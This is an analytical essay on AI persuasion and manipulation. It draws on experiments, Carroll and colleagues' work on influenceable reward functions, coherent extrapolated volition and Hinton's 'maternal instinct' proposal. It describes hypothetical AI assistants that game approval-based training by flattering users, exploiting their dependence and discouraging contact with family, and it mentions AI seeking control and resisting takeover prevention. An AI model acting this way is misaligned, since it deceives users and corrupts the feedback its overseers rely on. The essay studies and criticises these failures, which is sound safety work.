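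In newer experiments, AI was clearly more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

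AI also increased donations in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to an experienced canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizeable effects on signing petitions and giving to charity. But it found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on behaviour, so a chatbot that changes people's opinions won't necessarily change what they do.

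AI's advantage in the debates seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, whether or not they were accurate, and listeners were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

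Most of the effect had also worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. But these were mostly short conversations with a stranger. A child hears her parents every day for years and might keep more of what they tell her, as might someone who talks to the same AI every day.

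### How well do they predict individuals?

An AI can out-argue a debating champion without knowing much about the listener. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which rich factual content mattered more than tailoring the message, although studies disagree about how much tailoring helps.

Researchers test prediction more directly with digital twins, which are language models set up to answer questions as one particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins built from more than 500 answers per person. They predicted further answers with 71.7 percent accuracy, about 88 percent of the accuracy of using people's own earlier answers to predict their later ones. Twins built from interviews and surveys reached 86 percent of that benchmark on questions from a large American social survey.

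These scores are less impressive than they look. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that a model given only demographic facts, such as a person's age and sex, scored 74 percent on the same measure, so knowing the individual well added only 12 points. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 66 percent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found in one test that the twins varied less than the real people did. A model can get a low average error by guessing that everyone is fairly typical, because most people are. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) checked for this in personality questionnaires and found that many of the models stayed close to such averages. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but it was only partly successful.

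GPT-4 dates from 2023, so stronger models may well do better. But even a perfect score on these tests would not show the predictive ability Byrnes has in mind, because they measure only how well a model can guess what a person would answer now. They don't test whether it can predict how she would respond to each thing it might say, or what she will believe in twenty years.

The evidence so far therefore shows a large gap between an AI and any one person in persuasion, but not a large one in prediction. Predicting a crowd is easier than predicting one person. A campaign doesn't need to know which of its opponents will change their minds after a conversation with an AI if it knows that about half of them will.

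### Marks of manipulation that don't depend on equality

Even if the prediction gap becomes large, some criteria for manipulation should still apply, because they don't require the choice to be uncaused or the influencer to be bad at predicting.

One test, central to Noggle's trickery account, is whether the influencer leads someone to believe what the influencer thinks is false. This is easier to apply when the influencer can predict the other person much better than the reverse. A father who misleads his daughter with a true statement can say he didn't realise how she would take it, but an AI that foresaw her false conclusion couldn't use that excuse. The test is harder to apply to today's chatbots, because someone would first have to establish what a model treats as true.

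Concealment is another. We can ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew what the influencer was doing and why. The father who paid his daughter to play the recorder so that she would give it up would have failed if she had known his reason. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines an AI with a list of experiences that would make someone care more about cats or more about dogs, with the earlier ones having more influence. Everything on the list might be true, and the order would still decide which animal she preferred. If the AI told her that it had put the cats first because it wanted her to prefer them, she could ask to see the dogs first.

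A parent can manipulate a child by exploiting the child's dependence, as when a mother goes silent until her daughter agrees to visit Grandpa. This kind of manipulation doesn't require the two to be equals. An AI could do much the same to a lonely man by becoming less friendly whenever he disagreed with it. Predicting him would only help it pick the evening when he could least bear the coldness.

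Shutting out other influences is also easy to recognise, for example when an AI discourages a woman from talking to her sister. But this sign of manipulation becomes less useful as the prediction gap grows. An AI that could foresee what the sister would say could encourage the visit and prepare the woman to dismiss what she hears, like the parents who let Uncle Tom come round but tell their child that he is lost. The woman would need advice from someone the AI couldn't predict so well, or from another AI at least as capable.

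Byrnes could accept all of this and still have his engineering problem, because he needs goals simple enough to build into an AI, and "don't exploit dependence" isn't simple. The marks also leave a difficult case unresolved. Suppose an AI tells the churchgoer only what it believes, explains why it raises each subject, never uses her reliance on it, and urges her to talk to her priest. It still correctly predicts that she will leave the church, and that a different honest conversation would have led her to stay.

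Another suggestion from the discussion of Byrnes's essay is to ask whether the outcome depends on the person. If the AI would have got anyone out of the church, whatever they cared about, it is manipulating her. If it would have helped her stay had she cared more about the choir than the creed, she has helped to decide the outcome, even though the AI predicted it. This test works for a woman of forty, but a two-year-old has no views about the choir or the creed, so the outcome can depend on very little about her.

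## Could later endorsement be the standard for an AI that shapes people?

Later endorsement is a poor standard for judging parents, because an upbringing helps to produce the approval that is meant to justify it. The same problem could arise with an AI that advises a woman about her church. If she is glad of the advice ten years later, it seems odd for anyone else to object, but the AI may have helped to produce her approval. The problem could be worse with an AI, because a company could train it to produce approval, while parents do so unreliably and often without trying.

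### Training for approval

Suppose a company tests two versions of an AI assistant that helps people decide whether to move to another city for work. The first explains what each choice would involve and lets people decide. A year later, 70 percent of its users approve of how it influenced them. The second gives the same information but also shapes what people approve of. It praises whatever they are about to choose, reminds them every few weeks how well things have turned out, and gently discourages them from calling the friend who thought their choice was a mistake. A year later, 99 percent approve. If the company trains the assistant to maximise approval, it will get the second version.

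This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. This kind of training tests many small variations in behaviour and strengthens those that score higher. Subtracting points for manipulation helps only where someone can detect it. If reviewers take 20 points off the second version for its remarks about the friend, it still wins by 79 to 70, and training now also rewards making those remarks subtler.

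The company also loses information it needs. Out of 1,000 users, 300 don't approve of the first version, and some of them have good reasons. Perhaps that version didn't warn parents of small children how much they would miss having grandparents nearby. Only 10 users don't approve of the second version, even if it makes the same mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described a cruder form of the problem in his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. If people press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, the AI may end up filling the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward, and it no longer needs people to do so. An AI that needs people's sincere approval instead has a reason to change them.

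Companies already train chatbots partly on approval. In a common method, people compare replies, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The method can therefore reward a model for flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

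### Which Bob should the AI please?

Carroll and colleagues show that an obvious remedy, counting the preferences people had before the AI influenced them, can also go wrong, as can every other choice they consider.

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of possible situations, possible actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. If the reward function represents what a person wants, this setup assumes that her wants never change.

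Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same person may therefore score the same action differently at different times. Sometimes no policy is best under every reward function she could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*, because someone has to decide which of those reward functions should count.

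In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out scoring each showing at −100. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to normal. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and the AI has three turns:

| Whose preferences count | Show him conspiracy theories every turn | Leave him alone |
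|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 0 |

The middle row adds one bad turn to two good ones (−100 + 100 + 100). Systems that recommend videos or articles are often trained in roughly this way, since each click shows what the user wants at that moment. Later endorsement, in the bottom row, does worst. By that standard, the AI should convert Bob even if it has only one turn, because the Bob who judges the conversion is already a conspiracy theorist.

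Carroll and colleagues give a less dramatic example, in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied.

Judging the AI by Bob's initial preferences gives the right answer only because those preferences were sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it will keep him one, and if he later stops believing the theories, it will convert him back. Asking him again every year won't necessarily help, because he may ask for more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted in his first week may keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that brought him to therapy.

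An AI that serves someone's earlier preferences can even change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate being one. An AI that counts only his original ambition will urge him to become a poet and then to keep at it, however miserable he is.

### Limiting the AI's influence

Another option is to judge the AI by the preferences people would have had if it had done nothing. This resembles Max Harms's proposal to penalise an AI for changing people's values. It avoids freezing Bob's opinions, since people change their minds without any help from AI. But it gives a tutor or a therapist no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway. Derek also still becomes a poet, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the AI to change how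 people's preferences develop, but in most of their examples that rule would prevent the AI from doing anything.

Making the AI short-sighted helps prevent some kinds of influence. An AI that considers only the next minute can't plan to make someone dependent on it over a year. It can still show people clickbait, which gets a click now but loses their trust later. An AI that planned further ahead might avoid clickbait to keep their trust, but it could also manipulate them more slowly.

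Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. Suppose an AI scores each moment by the preferences she has at that moment. If her average score per step would be higher in the second state than it could ever be in the first, the AI will move her there, however large the initial loss, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, if changing her mind loses 1,000 points and then gains one extra point a day, the loss is made up after 1,000 days. This matters for AI companions, which people may talk to for years.

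Carroll and colleagues' own proposal lets an AI influence someone only if every self that person could become would rate the AI's policy at least as highly as having no AI. From the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be made better for one self without making it worse for another. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also gives the conspiracy theorist he could become a veto over anything that self would dislike. Often the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

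They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose a boy scores his first violin lesson at −100 and later lessons at +100, and loses interest whenever the lessons stop. His scores match Bob's, but most people would think better of his teacher than of Bob's AI. So a record of who approves of what, and when, isn't enough to show whether the influence was legitimate.

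### What people would want if they knew more

Bob the conspiracy theorist is mistaken about the world, so perhaps the AI should do what he would want if he weren't mistaken. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to everyone. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes it as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The AI would then act on the wants that most of them would share, such as not being turned into paperclips.

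This is idealised endorsement on the largest possible scale. Yudkowsky wanted to keep an AI's builders from imposing their values on everyone else. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

The proposal has an advantage over asking people afterwards. The standard is what Bob would have wanted on reflection, starting from the way he was before he met the AI. His later approval doesn't count, so the AI can't improve its score by changing him.

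But "grown up farther together" describes another upbringing, and someone has to decide what kind. Bob might grow up with scientists, monks or his own cousins, and come to want different things in each case. The choice may change only some of what an adult with settled values would want, but it could change nearly everything a two-year-old would want.

The results may also conflict with each other. A commenter in a forum discussion titled *CEV* argues that the further the AI extrapolates from what people want now, the harder it becomes to find anything they all want. The commenter would find common ground first and extrapolate from that. This seems more likely to lead to agreement, but it might also extrapolate from prejudices that most people share today.

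Another problem is that Bob can't ask his wiser self whether he would thank the AI. He has to trust the AI's prediction, including its view of what counts as wiser. Arbital presents the idea as something to try only with an extremely advanced AI, and only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. Carroll and colleagues add that picking one set of preferences as correct is itself a moral judgement, and that serving those preferences may still change the person, as it did with Derek.

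### Tarsney's test

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a more modest standard for what an AI tells people. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from what they would choose under them. Those conditions are roughly that a person has the relevant information and enough time to think.

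People can sometimes be in these conditions, unlike the ones in Yudkowsky's proposal. To test its assistant without relying on how pleased users are a year later, the company with the moving assistant could give some people a balanced briefing and two weeks to decide. Suppose 40 percent of them choose to move. If 41 percent of the first version's users move and 75 percent of the second version's do, the second version is probably leading many people away from what they would have chosen.

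Tarsney's test is also based on effects rather than the AI's intentions, so it applies even if nobody, including the AI, meant to mislead. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that the trickery account works well when someone uses an AI as a tool for fraud, but is harder to apply when the AI itself seems to be manipulating people, because many researchers doubt that AI systems have intentions.

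For the same reason, the test can miss bad methods that lead to the right choice. If a girl would choose to visit her grandfather after thinking about it, her mother isn't leading her away from that choice by refusing to speak to her until she agrees, but most people would still call the mother's behavior manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats harm from the process of persuasion separately from harm from its outcome, and counts deception as a process harm because it bypasses people's ability to decide rationally.

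The test also works better for a single conversation than for years of conversations. Suppose a chatbot has gradually taught a man to distrust his sister. Giving him accurate information and two weeks to think may not undo this, because his distrust will affect how he weighs the information. The same problem arises with children raised by their parents and with adults who have talked to the same AI every evening since they were fifteen.

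Some AI companies already use a form of idealised endorsement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They accept a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But they define manipulation separately, as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, so a user's satisfaction wouldn't excuse it.

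### An AI mother

People might need fewer tests if they could rely on an AI to care about them. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies" (Fortune, 2025). He expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doesn't think people can keep such systems in check by dominating them (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

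Hinton argues that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he applies this even to an AI that can rewrite its own code. The argument has some force, since a mother who loves her baby wouldn't take a pill to stop loving it. But it relies on the AI endorsing whatever instinct its builders gave it. If they got the instinct slightly wrong, the AI might protect the wrong version just as firmly.

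Shibu (2025) notes in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* that Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build such an instinct. TechCentral.ie reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. Engineers therefore can't simply copy the mechanism, though another might do the same job. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* doubts that there is a single maternal instinct to copy, and notes Hinton's remark that mothers also face social pressure to look after their children. An AI that no one could hold to account would face much less of that pressure.

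Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton's proposal was "the wrong way to frame it", in a report carried by ABC 17 News. She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't choose which language or religion she teaches it.

Caring about someone also doesn't rule out manipulating them. Hinton mainly wants to prevent AI from killing or replacing people, and a caring AI might well be less likely to do that. But it might also lie to adults for their own good, as parents do to four-year-olds, and the adults wouldn't outgrow being treated this way.

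### When people shape the AI

The problem of later endorsement also arises when people shape an AI. Askell and Carlsmith compare shaping Claude to raising a child, but say that Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and also has a commercial incentive. They hope that Claude will examine the values in its constitution and come to hold them as its own.

Anthropic uses the same document in training. According to its *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude also uses the document to generate training material, including rankings of possible responses, which can help train later versions. If a later Claude then approves of the constitution, its approval looks much like the old clown's gratitude to his father. *Claude’s Constitution*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Mythos Preview model, raises this circularity in training as a problem.

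Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to endorse its values because they think endorsement would be good for Claude, and that values Claude has examined and endorsed would hold up better under pressure than imposed ones. Neither reason requires endorsement to be evidence that the values are right. Endorsement may make values hold up better, but it would do the same for bad values, just as Bob's belief in conspiracy theories holds up well under pressure.

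They also want to know whether Claude, after reflection, disagrees with anything in the document. As with grown children, disagreement is probably more informative than approval, because the training pushes toward approval. But it isn't conclusive, since imperfect training can produce odd opinions that nobody intended.

AI developers could run a check that parents can't. They could train one model on this constitution and another on a very different one, then ask each to assess both documents. If each model rates the document it was trained on higher, its approval mostly reflects its training. If both rate the same argument as convincing, that is better evidence for the argument, though their agreement could also come from having learned from much the same human writing.

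### Where the comparison with parents fails

Most parents are trying to end their child's dependence on them. A father who teaches his daughter to cross the road expects her to walk to school without him one day. But a company usually earns more if its users keep coming back. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest, but a company that follows this advice may lose customers to one that doesn't.

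There are also many parents, and they disagree. If one couple raises a son to distrust doctors, his friends' parents probably won't teach their children the same, and he can compare what they say. A single AI model may talk to millions of people. Askell and Carlsmith worry that if it nudged them all towards its own views, people would come to think more alike. Contact with other adults protects a child from her parents' mistakes, but it would protect a woman less from an AI's mistakes if her sister and priest consult the same AI. A rival company's AI could help, unless the two were trained in similar ways and make the same mistakes.

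Parents are human and were once children. They know what it is like to discover that someone has lied to them, and much of what is good for them is also good for their children. When a parent misjudges which fears or hopes fit a situation, another person can usually recognise the mistake. AI systems learn much from human writing, so they may share many human standards, but it is harder to tell where their standards differ from ours.

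Parents can't reliably make their children approve of how they were raised, so a grown child's approval is at least weak evidence that her parents treated her well. If an AI could get 99 percent of people to approve of whatever it did, their approval would be almost no evidence that it had treated them well.

Another difference makes the standard for AI stricter. Parents can't avoid shaping a two-year-old's values, but an AI that helps a forty-year-old plan her week can mostly leave her values as they are. If it has a reason to change them, it can explain the reason and ask her first.

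### Complaints instead of approval

Philosophers have suggested ways to repair the later endorsement standard for parents. The one that applies best to an AI is to check whether the person has a reasonable complaint about how she was treated, even if she never makes it. The complaint could come from her as she was before the AI influenced her, as she is afterwards, or as she would have been without the influence. This resembles Carroll and colleagues' veto, but only reasonable complaints count, which rules out Bob the conspiracy theorist's complaint that the AI didn't mislead him.

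This version handles their other examples fairly well. Alice can complain that the assistant quietly worked against her instructions. She would have no such complaint if it had changed her mind by showing her good evidence that fast food wasn't making her ill. Derek can't reasonably object if an AI helps him try the life he always wanted, but he can if it keeps pushing him after he has found out that he hates it.

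Approval can still be evidence, as it can for parents, but the company shouldn't train the AI to increase it. Choosing between versions by approval rating is a mild form of such training, so the company would do better to use its surveys to find out what went wrong for people who disapprove.

Someone besides the AI and the company that profits from it has to help decide which complaints are reasonable. Researchers still disagree about what makes a change in someone's values legitimate, a question Nora Ammann has called the problem of legitimate value change. The question is somewhat easier to answer for adults than for children. Most people would agree that an adult can expect an AI not to lie to her, to tell her what it is trying to achieve, and to stop when she asks.

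The hardest case is the woman whose AI can foresee that one honest conversation will lead her to leave her church and another will lead her to stay. Although both are honest, she would have a complaint if the AI chose between them according to the outcome it wanted, because it would then be deciding her religion for her. The AI can't have every possible honest conversation with her, but it can tell her that the order of topics is likely to matter and let her choose where to start.
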